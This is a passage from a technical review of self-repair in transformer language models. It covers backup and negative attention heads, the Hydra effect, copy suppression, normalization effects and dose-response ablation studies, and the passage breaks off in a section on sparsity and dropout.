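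The researchers traced this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of the 26 detect the repeated name, and others steer attention away from it. Three *name-mover heads* (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to the correct name but lower its logit. The researchers called these negative name movers and guessed that they help the model avoid confident mistakes.

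To check that they hadn't missed any name mover heads, the researchers ablated all three at once. They replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the name's identity but keeps the information that a name belongs there. The logit difference fell by only 5%. For the average logit difference of 3.56, a drop of that size would lower the odds from about 35 to 1 to about 29 to 1.

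After the ablation, other heads raised the logit of the correct name. The researchers picked the eight that then had the most direct influence and called them *backup name movers*. These heads had not normally moved the correct name to the output before the ablation. Four of them behaved much like the name movers, and two attended to both names equally and copied both. One favored the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

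Gong and colleagues later found that removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference by somewhat more, 0.28 out of 2.57, or 11%. They also found that removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, as one would expect if some of these heads can stand in for others.

The redundancy may come partly from the narrowness of the task. The original researchers noted that training is unlikely to favor perfectly redundant parts, but that parts that do different work across all of a model's training text can look redundant on one type of sentence. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads sometimes move names in more general text even without any ablation. A head can therefore be a backup for one kind of input and a main component for another.

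The 26-head circuit was incomplete even with the backup heads included. The researchers searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the full model behave differently. The worst sets produced a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit was missing components that affected the answer when certain heads were removed.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a much larger model and on a different task. They used a Chinchilla-family model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, and gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They removed whole attention or feed-forward layers, one at a time, by replacing the layer's output with its output from 15 other prompts. They measured the change in the logit of the token that the intact model had ranked first.

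For most prompts and layers, ablation changed this logit by less than the layer's direct effect. In McGrath and colleagues' examples, removing attention layer 18 led attention layer 20 to contribute substantially more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the *Hydra effect* after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. They concede that the comparison isn't exact, because sometimes only one head grows in importance and the output does not fully recover.

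In the intact model, many late feed-forward layers lowered the logit of the leading token, an effect McGrath and colleagues call *erasure*. When the researchers removed an attention layer that had been promoting the token, these feed-forward layers lowered its logit less.

Two small examples based on their toy model show how erasure differs from a takeover. In both, an early component adds 1 to a logit.

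- **Erasure.** A later component contributes −1, so the output is 0. After an ablation of the early component, the later one has nothing to cancel and contributes 0, so the output is still 0.
- **Takeover.** A later component contributes 0 while the early one is working, so the output is 1. After the ablation, the later component contributes 1 itself, and the output is still 1.

Ablating an early component can have zero total effect for two reasons. The component's contribution may never have reached the output, or another component may have supplied the missing function.

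In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two kinds of reaction together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer with a direct effect of 1 would lower the logit by about 0.3. Attention layers provided more of the compensation after early ablations, and feed-forward layers provided more after late ones. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where a linear fit to the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance. The image of a new head growing fits worst at that layer, because almost all of the compensation came from feed-forward layers lowering the logit less than they normally do.

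The experiment removed whole layers, so it could not identify the parts responsible for the self-repair. It also measured only the logit. McGrath and colleagues note that a compensating layer might also replace information the removed layer had supplied to later layers, and that testing this would require ablating several layers at once.

### Heads that suppress copying

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, returned to GPT-2 small and to one of the two negative heads, 10.7. They found that its opposition to the correct name was an instance of something it does in all kinds of text:

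1. Earlier layers predict that a word already in the text will come next. For "All's fair in love and", they predict "love" again.
2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes other continuations, such as "war", more likely.

To measure how much of the head's behavior is copy suppression, the researchers ablated everything else it does. Copy suppression alone accounted for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions in ordinary web text.

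In the name task, the correct answer is also a word that has already appeared. The name movers promote it, and head 10.7 suppresses it in response. Without the name movers, the prediction is weaker, so head 10.7 suppresses it less and the logit of the correct name recovers. Head 10.7 is thus a *counterweight*, a component whose effect opposes another's in the intact network and weakens when the other is removed.

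McDougall and colleagues calculated how much of the self-repair in the name task each later component explains. If component c contributes x_c to the logit difference before the name movers are ablated and y_c afterward, its share is

(y_c − x_c) / Σ_i (y_i − x_i),

where the sum covers all the components after the name movers. A counterweight that goes from −2 to −1 gets the same credit as a backup that goes from 0 to 1. The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, together explained 39%. Much of the recovery that had first drawn attention to the backup heads therefore came from suppression wearing off. The figure is a share of the net change, so any component whose contribution fell after the ablation makes the other shares larger. It also applies to one task in one small model.

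When the name movers copy a name, the negative heads attend to it more, while the backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers reverses both reactions, so the negative heads suppress the name less and the backups copy it more. It is still unclear which signal the backups react to. McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the earlier heads' output that directly predicts the correct name, but this made little difference to most of the backups, so something else in that output must control them.

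Even suppression has some backup. When head 10.7 suppresses a word, it leaves a weaker prediction for head 11.10, in the next layer, to suppress. Ablating head 10.7 leaves that prediction stronger, so head 11.10 suppresses it more.

These heads improve an undamaged model's predictions by lowering the probability of words it would otherwise repeat, so they need not have developed as protection against damage. Head 10.7 also restrains the model's confidence. Removing the head's direct effect was enough to turn GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident overall. McDougall and colleagues don't know why such heads form, but they suggest several possible benefits, none of which depends on damage to the model.

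### Single heads on ordinary text

Both the name task and the factual prompts are narrow, and the Hydra experiments removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda instead tested single heads on ordinary text. They ablated each head of Pythia-1B in turn on a million tokens from the Pile, the model's training data, and ran similar tests on GPT-2 and LLaMA models. Because a typical head has a sizable direct effect on only a few tokens, much of their analysis used the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest.

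Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete, and ablating them still lowered the correct token's logit slightly on average. The amount of self-repair also varied widely between tokens. For the same head, later components might make up almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another, so that ablating the head improved the prediction. For some heads with substantial direct effects, the direct effect on a token was not clearly related to the change in its logit. McGrath and colleagues had seen a similar lack of correlation after removing layers. Rushing and Nanda had suspected the cause was that removing a whole layer is too drastic, but the problem persisted with single heads.

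Self-repair ranges from nothing to more than a head's whole direct effect, so no fixed correction can recover a head's importance from its ablation score. Dividing every score by 0.3, for example, would correct for 70% repair, but it would overstate the importance of heads with less repair and understate that of heads with more.

Rushing and Nanda are less worried about self-repair in studies that only need to know whether a component matters. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they often stay near the top of the ranking even when self-repair hides a large fraction of their effect. Components near the cutoff are more likely to be misclassified.

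Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, although no later attention or feed-forward layers could compensate for them. In this model, the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer run in parallel, so the output of a last-layer head passes only through the final normalization and the matrix that produces the logits.

### Repair by the final normalization

The final normalization divides the residual stream by a number S, which is proportional to the stream's length. If ablating a last-layer head changes this number to S′, the new logit is (S/S′)(logit + ΔDE). Subtracting the old logit gives

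Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

The first term is the effect of rescaling the original logit, and the second is the loss of the head's direct effect, also rescaled. Suppose the original logit is 10 and the head's direct effect is 0.5. If the ablation shortens the stream so that S/S′ = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. Self-repair is 0.5 − 0.31 = 0.19, even though no other component's output has changed. If S/S′ = 1.06, the change is 0.6 − 0.53 = +0.07, so removing a helpful head raises the correct token's logit.

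When a head strongly raises the correct token's logit, other components often raise it too, so their outputs point in similar directions and together lengthen the residual stream. Ablating the head therefore shortens the stream, since the replacement output is unlikely to point the same way. Rushing and Nanda measured how often this happened for head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The stream got shorter (S/S′ above 1) on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. In another head of the same model, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even where the head had been increasing it.

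This kind of repair multiplies the logits left by the rest of the model, whether or not they favor the correct token, and restores none of the information the head carried. If the remaining components favor a wrong token by 2, a ratio of 1.02 increases its lead to 2.04. Normalization can therefore hide the loss of a head when many other components support the same answer, but it cannot replace a function that only the lost head performed.

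Rushing and Nanda estimate the contribution of normalization at around 30%. They calculated this by dividing the repair due to normalization by the head's direct effect, but elsewhere they describe the result as a share of self-repair. These quantities can differ a lot. For example, if a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and normalization supplies 0.15 of a total repair of 0.3, then normalization accounts for 30% of the direct effect but half of the repair.

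The raw fractions were often too extreme to average sensibly, so Rushing and Nanda kept only the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects and limited each token's value to between 0 and 100%. An average of 30% could mean that normalization restores 30% of the direct effect on every token, or that it restores all or more of it on three tokens in ten and nothing on the rest. Rushing and Nanda treat the number as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), which uses a different task and method, attributes at most 4.5% of the compensation it examines to normalization.

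Researchers can remove this source of repair by holding S at its original value during the ablation. When Gong and colleagues did this in the name task, the backup heads stood out more clearly, so normalization is unlikely to explain why those heads become important.

### Neurons that ease their opposition

Rushing and Nanda also looked for the neurons responsible for the erasure that McGrath and colleagues had seen in whole feed-forward layers. Suppose an early head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, for a net contribution of 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. By the formula, self-repair is −0.3 − (−1) = 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call this *anti-erasure*. Copy suppression works the same way, but with an attention head instead of a neuron.

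Researchers ablated one attention head before the final feed-forward layer in each of four models and measured how every neuron in that layer responded. A few neurons often supplied a large part of the repair. On more than 40% of the tokens tested in LLaMA-7B, whose feed-forward layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most active repairing neuron restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect. In the smaller models, the top repairing neurons usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. In LLaMA-7B, only the top repairing neuron did so on average.

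The neurons responsible for the repair varied with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that repaired most on more than 16% of the tokens. Deleting a fixed handful of neurons would therefore not switch off self-repair for this head in general, though it might for a particular type of prompt.

Focusing on the neurons that react most can also make self-repair look simpler than it is. Roughly 60% of the neurons in the final feed-forward layer barely reacted, while the other 40% made small changes in both directions that largely cancelled out. The top repairing neurons can together contribute more than the whole layer's repair because other neurons make the prediction worse.

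### Later layers that finish the job

Copy suppression, normalization and anti-erasure can all produce self-repair without any component taking over a lost function. But the backup name movers do start to copy the correct name, which needs a different explanation. Rushing and Nanda discuss a tentative one, the *iterative inference hypothesis*. On this view, the residual stream holds a provisional answer, and many layers act to reduce whatever error remains in it. The first head able to perform a function does so and leaves a signal that it has been done. If that head is missing, the signal is absent, and a later head with the same ability performs the function instead.

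The researchers tested this by feeding the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers receive. The backup heads began to move names, which fits the idea that both groups respond to a shared cue that the name movers normally remove. The researchers also added the output of individual heads back into those heads' own input. Some heads then contributed less as more was added, as one would expect if a head stops writing its output when that output is already present. Others contributed more, which the hypothesis does not obviously predict.

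The hypothesis can't cover every function. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that heads that attend to the previous token, and *induction heads*, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, do not seem to get repaired. Some tasks require several steps in a fixed order. If a head's output is the input to the next step, a head several layers later may come too late to replace it.

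Iterative inference would also give a model some ability to compensate for missing parts, even if it was trained with every part intact. During training, a head may sometimes fail to complete its task on unusual text, and a later head that can complete it improves the prediction. The later head could then do the same when a researcher ablates the first.

### What these studies imply about dropout

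Self-repair does not require dropout. It occurs in Chinchilla, which was trained without any dropout, not even the kind that skips whole layers, and in the Pythia models, which also had none. McGrath and colleagues think this disproves the idea that dropout caused the backup heads in GPT-2.

Dropout may still have created or strengthened some of GPT-2's backup heads, even if other models developed compensation for other reasons. One reason to doubt this is that ordinary dropout removes scattered activations and almost never silences three whole attention heads at once. The experiments with image classifiers and skipped layers showed that robustness to one kind of damage often doesn't extend to another.

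McGrath and colleagues conjecture that the pressure for self-repair has a different source. Training might occasionally break a component by accident, and a model that could cope with such "natural dropout" would learn better. This would explain why a model uses parameters to protect against ablations it will never encounter in use. There is less to explain if much of self-repair is a by-product of normalization or of heads and neurons that are useful for other reasons.

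The studies' figures do not show which model repaired itself better, because they are shares of different quantities. Removing three heads from GPT-2 small reduced the total logit difference by only 5%, while the Chinchilla model recovered about 70% of the loss in logit that the ablation would otherwise have caused. The models also differ in size, training data and architecture, and the researchers removed different kinds of component on different tasks.

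The evidence on copy suppression has a similar problem. McDougall and colleagues also found it in Pythia models, but more weakly than in GPT-2. Pythia has no dropout, but it also uses separate matrices to read tokens in and to produce logits, whereas GPT-2 uses one matrix for both. Sharing a matrix may push a model toward predicting the current token again, which would make it more likely to develop heads that suppress repetition. Either difference could explain the weaker effect.

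Informal evidence also comes from GPT-Neo, which is about the same size as GPT-2 small and reportedly had no dropout. In the forum discussion of *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild w/ Authors*, Arthur Conmy, who worked on the original name-task study, wrote that compensation still seemed to occur in GPT-Neo, "just to a lesser extent". He had tested four induction heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. Ablating any of three heads improved the model's predictions, while ablating the fourth made them worse. But after the fourth was ablated, ablating the other three made the predictions even worse, so the model had apparently begun to rely on them.

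This example shows that a head's role can reverse after an ablation. It may also be an exception to Rushing and Nanda's impression that induction heads don't get repaired. But Conmy gave no figure for how much weaker compensation was than in GPT-2. Other participants in the discussion described GPT-Neo as unusual for its size in several ways, so dropout is only one of several possible causes of any difference.

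Zhou and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison. They found that removing a dominant head harmed translation models less if the models had been trained with head dropout. But they measured only the damage to the translations, so head dropout may have increased self-repair, or it may have made the dominant heads less dominant. For example, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and self-repair of 0.3 causes a net loss of 0.2, and so does removing a head with a direct effect of 0.2 and no self-repair.

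No published study appears to have measured self-repair in language models that differ only in dropout. Researchers have pretrained Pythia models at several dropout rates to study the effect on accuracy, so some suitable models exist. A good test would ablate every head in models with different dropout rates and compare self-repair among heads with similar direct effects, because the same head may have different functions in different models. It would hold the final normalization fixed and record separately how much later components add after the ablation and how much less other components counteract the head's effect. It would also need several training runs at each dropout rate to distinguish the effect of dropout from variation between runs.

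## Tests of what self-repair is: dormant backups or standing opposition

The ablation studies left two explanations of self-repair. Backups could take over from a missing component, or counterweights that opposed the component could weaken once it is gone. Two studies from 2026 each made one of these explanations measurable. In July, Gong and colleagues published a method for finding dormant backups. In October, Ahmad and colleagues argued that what looks like a backup switching on is a response already built into the intact model.

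The difference matters when removing a capability, because deleting a backup along with the main component removes more of the capability, while deleting a component that opposes the capability strengthens it.

### A backup that looks irrelevant

Gong and colleagues proved that measurements of single units in the intact model can miss a backup completely. Their proof uses a small invented circuit. Let q be 1 while the main component works and 0 once it is gone, and let b be 1 while the backup is on and 0 after its ablation. The output is

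output = q + (1 − q)b.

In the intact model q is 1, so the second term vanishes and the output is 1 whatever b is. Suppose we add an irrelevant component n, which is just as active as the backup but has no connection to the output. Ablating either one doesn't change the output, and neither does a small change in its activity, so gradients (which estimate the effect of small changes) are zero for both. A score built from activity, gradients and single ablations therefore can't rank the backup above the irrelevant component. Once the main component is gone, the output equals b, so ablating the backup reduces the output to zero, while ablating n still has no effect.

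This is the earlier example of units A and B, either of which is enough, written as a formula. The solution is to measure each candidate twice. *Conditional co-ablation* scores a component u by

growth(u) = (size of u's ablation effect with the main set removed) − (size of u's ablation effect with the main set present).

The main set is the group of components whose backups the researcher wants to find. The size of an effect is

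size = Σ_i p_i (v_i − v̄)²,

averaged over the prompts, where v_i is the change in token i's logit, p_i is the token's probability in the intact model, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Changes to likely tokens count most. A change that moves every logit equally counts as zero, because it leaves the predictions as they were.

The subtraction removes any importance a component already had. A head with an effect of 0.5 in both states scores 0, while one that goes from 0.01 to 0.2 scores 0.19.

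Testing combinations of units usually becomes unmanageable as the number of units grows. Gong and colleagues proved that when a set of components is removed, the change in a candidate's effect on the logits is exactly the sum of the candidate's interactions with every combination of those components. Three heads form seven combinations, and removing all three together gives the total without measuring each interaction separately. Scoring 141 candidate heads this way takes 283 ablation runs. But the method does not help to find the main set, which the researcher has to know beforehand.

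### Recovering the name movers' backups

GPT-2 small's name task is a rare case where the method can be checked, because *Interpretability in the Wild* had already identified eight backup heads. Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads by growth. They scored each ranking by its ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking scores 0.5.

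| How the heads are ranked | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best score from the intact model, based on gradients | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in the ablation effect | 0.941 |
| Growth after removing three matched wrong heads | about 0.40 |

The last row is a control. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal hurt task performance and shifted the model's output. Removing these sets did not expose the backups, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers rather than to any disturbance.

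Despite an ROC-AUC of 0.941, only four of the eight known backups were among the eight heads with the highest growth. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them raised the ROC-AUC to 0.984 and put all eight backups in the top 20, although division is unstable when the intact effect is close to zero.

The proof is also limited to activity, gradients and single ablations, and does not cover the weights or what a head attends to. In the intact model, the backups already attended to the correct name about six times as strongly as other heads did, and ranking heads by this attention alone identified the backups with an ROC-AUC of 0.96. Someone who knows what the main component does can therefore look for others that are wired to do the same thing.

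Removing the eight backups alone lowered the margin of 2.57 between the two names by only 0.30, about as much as removing the three name movers (0.28). Removing all 11 heads lowered it by 1.30, or 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects, leaving about half of the margin.

To check that the backups do some of the repair, the researchers removed the name movers and held the backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that the backups could not respond. Holding them fixed lowered the margin by a further 0.57. Holding the eight heads with the highest growth fixed instead lowered it by 0.90, so some heads outside the original list seem to take part in the repair.

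The evidence beyond this task is weaker. In 12 tests on GPT-2 small, covering four kinds of head, a head's growth usually correlated positively with its measured contribution to repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the researchers removed four induction heads together with ten more heads chosen by various methods. Removing the ten with the highest growth always did more damage than removing ten random heads. Averaged over model families, it did 6.7 times as much damage, compared with 6.9 times for heads chosen by a gradient score from the intact model, so measuring growth had no clear advantage on this test.

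### Ablation as a dose

Deleting a component gives only two states to compare, with and without it, so it can't show whether a later component switches on suddenly or responds gradually. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the intervention. They asked four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) whether statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. They measured the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the words for the right answer minus that of the words for the wrong one.

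In each model, one or two neurons formed a *core* that carried much of the verdict. Giving the core the values it takes on the partner statement lowered the margin by 53 to 57%. The *dose* λ expresses any replacement value v on a common scale:

λ = (v − m)/h,

where m is the midpoint between a core neuron's values on the two statements and h is half the difference between them, counted from the partner's value to the neuron's own. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps in the partner's value.

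Suppose a core neuron has a value of 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so that m = 3 and h = 2. Setting it to 3 is a dose of 0, and setting it to 1 is a dose of −1, a full swap. Zero ablation is a dose of (0 − 3)/2 = −1.5, so zeroing the neuron to remove its information pushes it past its value on the false statement.

At each dose, the researchers measured the contribution of later units one by one. They gave a unit the value it takes on the partner statement, with the core dosed there in the mirror-image way, and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive contribution supports the verdict, and a negative one opposes it. Between doses of 1 and −1, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

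contribution = own + γλ.

The first term, own, is what the unit contributes at a dose of zero. The slope γ describes how the unit responds to the core. A *relay* has a positive slope and contributes less as the core's signal weakens, as one would expect of a unit that passes the signal on. A unit with a negative slope contributes more as the signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call all such units counterweights. Their fitted lines give these contributions for three neurons:

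| Neuron | Slope γ | Intact (λ = 1) | Neutral (λ = 0) | Full swap (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 27, no. 13033 | −1.162 | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Mistral, layer 24, no. 4907 | −0.093 | 0.002 | 0.095 | 0.188 |
| Qwen, layer 25, no. 11824 | 0.045 | 0.113 | 0.068 | 0.023 |

The first neuron is a counterweight that opposes the verdict in the intact model and opposes it less as the core's signal weakens. The second contributes almost nothing in the intact model but supports the verdict once the core's signal is gone, as a dormant backup would. The third is a relay.

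### How far the straight line reaches

The researchers chose 97 candidates in advance, mostly neurons, because their output weights promote or suppress words for truth or falsity. Of these, 81 come after a core neuron and so can respond to it. The paper describes 68 of the 81 as following the law, 52 with negative slopes and 16 with positive ones, because their slopes differed reliably from zero. This criterion does not test whether the response is linear, so the 68 are better described as units that respond to the core. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold.

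To test the shape separately, the researchers fitted lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then ran doses of 0.5 and −0.5. The lines predicted the new results with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range and explained 65 to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. This accuracy required separate own terms for true and false statements, with a shared slope. With a single own term, the predictions for Mistral were worse than guessing each unit's average.

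Both new doses lie between doses already used for the fit, so any smooth curve would predict their responses fairly well. Straight segments between neighboring measurements predicted the new points better than the single line did, and a parabola did better still. The responses are therefore smooth and nearly linear, with a small but detectable bend. Past a full swap they level off, and the line no longer applies.

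The weights partly predict the size of a slope. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which the core writes to the residual stream with the directions that each later unit reads. The better the two matched, the larger the slope tended to be, with rank correlations from 0.55 in Llama to 0.82 in Gemma. This comparison could narrow the search for compensating units before any ablation, but it doesn't show whether the slope is positive or negative, which is the most useful fact, and it misses effects that travel through attention patterns. The match also predicted a unit's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicted the slope, so it may indicate general involvement in the verdict rather than compensation specifically.

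These results come from one task, judged at a single word of the answer, with candidates picked for their connection to truth and falsity. The ratio of counterweights to relays is therefore weak evidence about models in general. Ahmad and colleagues also state that their results do not rule out a component that is unconnected to the core in normal operation and becomes active only after an ablation.

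### Do the two accounts conflict?

The dormant-backup and standing-opposition accounts conflict less than their terms suggest. In the proof by Gong and colleagues, the backup contributes 1 − q, where q is the main component's signal. If q falls gradually from 1 to 0, the backup's contribution rises linearly from 0 to 1. A perfectly dormant backup can therefore follow the dose law with a negative slope, and the Mistral neuron in the table comes close to doing so.

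Dormancy describes where the line is when the model is intact, and the slope describes how it changes from there. A unit is dormant if its own term is positive and exactly cancels its slope. If its own term is smaller, the unit opposes the verdict in the intact model. If its own term is larger, the unit already supports the verdict and supports it more once the core's signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues call all three kinds of unit "counterweights", but so far the word has meant only a unit that opposes the verdict in the intact model.

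The growth score doesn't separate them either, because it squares the effect and so discards the sign. Measured on the margin alone, a head that switches from opposing the answer to supporting it, going from −0.1 to 0.3, has the same growth (0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08) as one that only increases its support from 0.1 to 0.3.

The two accounts differ mainly in how they expect a backup's effect to change as the main signal weakens. If the backup switches on, its effect would stay flat until the signal had fallen far enough, and then rise. Gong and colleagues tested this by turning the name movers down in steps of a quarter and measuring the margin lost by ablating an average backup.

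| Name movers' remaining output | Margin lost by ablating a backup |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.047 |
| 75% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 25% | 0.090 |
| 0% | 0.104 |

The steps are almost equal. The backups also have nearly half as much effect in the intact model as after the name movers are removed, so "dormant" exaggerates their inactivity. These results support a graded response, although they come from the study that proposed dormant backups.

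"Standing opposition" does not describe the backups well either. The direct effects on the margin between the two names show what the different groups of heads were doing:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 known backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

As a group, the backups supported the correct name from the start, and the opposition came from the other heads, which include the two negative name movers. The backups' contribution rose by 1.11 and that of the other heads by 1.16, so each group accounts for about half of the compensation among the heads. The other heads' total ended up positive, so some of their increase must be more than a loss of opposition. Self-repair on this task therefore involves both backups and standing opposition. The split roughly agrees with McDougall and colleagues' finding that the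 two negative heads explain 39% of the self-repair.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested their law on the name task. They treated name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core, shifted them by varying amounts toward the values they take when the two names are swapped, and measured ten heads in the two later layers. Seven had reliable slopes and nearly linear responses, and all seven slopes were negative. The researchers label five of the seven as backups, although one of these, 11.6, is not among the eight that Gong and colleagues use. The copy-suppression head, 10.7, had a slope of −0.886, seven times as steep as any other.

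The response of head 11.10, the other negative name mover, first fell and then rose. This head responds to the core largely through head 10.7, and when the researchers dosed 10.7 along with the core, 11.10's response became nearly linear.

Head 10.6 is the most interesting case, because Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup. Its direct effect on the margin rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they deleted the name movers. In the dose experiment, its slope was too close to zero to distinguish from no response. This could be a sign of a component that switches on only after a deletion, but the experiments differ in several ways:

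- The dose experiment left the third name mover, 10.0, free to respond, and it did contribute more.
- A swap makes the name movers copy the other name, whereas zero ablation silences them. A backup that responds to silence would have no reason to react to a swap.
- The slope depends on the value used to replace the head's output. With the method used in the true-or-false task, all ten heads had reliable slopes, including 10.6.

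The second difference points to a general gap in the dose experiments, which vary only the part of a component's output that distinguishes one answer from the other. A component could also react to how active another one is overall. Each measured point averages hundreds of prompts, so the curve would rise smoothly even if a neuron switched on at a different dose for each prompt. Dose curves for individual prompts, with deletions as well as swaps, would help settle whether any component truly switches on.

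### Two figures for normalization

Rushing and Nanda tentatively attributed 30% of self-repair to the final normalization, while Ahmad and colleagues attributed at most 4.5% to it. The figures measure different things, so both could be correct for the same model.

Deleting a head usually shortens the residual stream, so normalization strengthens the remaining signals. A swap replaces one ordinary value with another, so it need not shorten the stream, and doses beyond a full swap can lengthen it. At a full swap, normalization multiplied the remaining signals by between 0.99 and 1.08, depending on the model and the type of statement. Ahmad and colleagues say that their check does not apply to deletions.

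The two teams also measured different quantities. Rushing and Nanda divided the logit recovered through normalization by the removed head's direct effect. Ahmad and colleagues asked how much normalization could explain of the change in a single later neuron's contribution. In the earlier example, strengthening the remaining signals by 2% made up more than a third of a head's direct effect. The same 2% turns a neuron's contribution of −1 into −1.02. If the neuron's measured contribution rose to 0.5, normalization pushed it in the wrong direction. This happened in half of the cases that Ahmad and colleagues tabulated.

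The 4.5% is the highest value among those cases, which cover one prominent neuron in each of three models (Mistral was not included). It occurred at a dose far beyond a full swap; the highest value at a full swap was 0.6%. So normalization can't explain why these neurons change sides, but it may still hide much of the damage from deleting a head.

In the name task, the backups kept 81% of their growth when the normalization was held fixed, so the normalization accounts for about a fifth of the growth that Gong and colleagues measured after deleting the name movers.

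### Why self-repair would exist without dropout

McGrath and colleagues conjectured that, even in models trained without dropout, self-repair develops because components sometimes break by accident during training. The graded responses suggest that it could develop without any breakage. A component's signal is stronger on some texts than on others, and a later component that evens out this variation improves ordinary predictions.

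Suppose an early signal varies between 2 and 4 when it should always be 4. A later unit that adds half of the shortfall narrows the range to between 3 and 4. If a researcher deletes the early component, the signal falls to 0 and the same unit adds 2, making up half of the loss even though it did not develop to cope with deletion. Neither of the 2026 studies tested this explanation, but it fits their finding that later components respond to small changes as well as to complete removal.

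Opposition can be useful in the intact model too, as it is in copy suppression. Ahmad and colleagues found the same kind of response, in the same neurons, in the pretrained-only versions of all four models, so instruction tuning isn't the source of the opposition. In Qwen and Mistral, the responses were larger after instruction tuning.

Under the iterative-inference hypothesis, which Rushing and Nanda discuss, networks correct shortfalls as a general principle. We would then expect a nearly proportional response, since a larger error needs a larger correction. Relays fit the hypothesis less well because they contribute less when the core's signal is weak, and so pass the loss on.

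If layers correct errors in general, they should also cope with errors in the input. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers only on intact arithmetic sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and then tested them on sequences with some numbers deleted or replaced. The models often still predicted the next number correctly. In the larger, ten-layer model, replacing a damaged number's internal representation with the intact one made a large difference in the first layer and almost none after the third or fourth. By then, the information that mattered was at the undamaged positions. Removing all eight attention heads from any one layer did little harm on average.

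This is only indirect evidence about self-repair. Arithmetic sequences are redundant, since anyone can fill in the gap in 2, 4, _, 8. The models may have learned to use several numbers because this helps predict the next one, and become tolerant of damage as a result. Garg and Beck still increased this tolerance greatly by fine-tuning the model on moderately damaged sequences. Its accuracy then fell to half when 90% of the positions were damaged, compared with 40% before. If the same holds for missing components, dropout would strengthen a tolerance that models also develop without it.

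A more skeptical explanation is that self-repair is partly an artifact of ablation. Deleting a component can push activations outside their normal range, and how the rest of the model responds there may reveal little about how it normally works. In the name task, for example, mean ablation of head 9.6 fell outside the range between the two natural values for 40% of the prompt pairs, compared with 8% for head 9.9. In the true-or-false task, mean ablation could amount to a dose of more than 5 in either direction, because h is tiny for pairs with nearly equal values. Resampling from a balanced set of similar prompts is also erratic, because half of the replacements barely change the signal and the other half nearly reverse it.

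Ahmad and colleagues therefore argue that some of the variation Rushing and Nanda found between tokens could come from researchers unknowingly giving each token a different dose, but they did not reanalyze the earlier data.

The objection doesn't explain self-repair away. The nearly linear responses occurred at doses between 1 and −1, where every value of the core lies between two values that the model produces by itself. The combination may still be unusual, since the core's values then belong to one statement and the rest of the model's to another. Gong and colleagues used an even gentler intervention in the name task. They turned the name movers down by only a quarter, and the backups already made about a quarter of their full response.

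## Experiments that combine sparsity constraints with noise or dropout

Each backup unit that carries a function needs its own connections. Dropout makes those extra connections worthwhile, while a *sparsity constraint* discourages them by penalizing or limiting the number or size of connections or active units. The most common kind is an *L1 penalty*, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss and tends to push small weights to zero. An *L2 penalty* adds their squares and mostly shrinks the large ones. A network trained with both dropout and an L1 penalty has to balance having too few backups against having too many.

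### A price for every copy

The following calculation is only an illustration. It returns to the linear network with one input and one output, where the products of incoming and outgoing weights must add up to 1. Suppose k units share the function equally and each unit's two weights are equal. Every weight is then 1/√k, and the penalties are:

- **Dropout:** (p/q)/k, as derived earlier, which falls as k grows.
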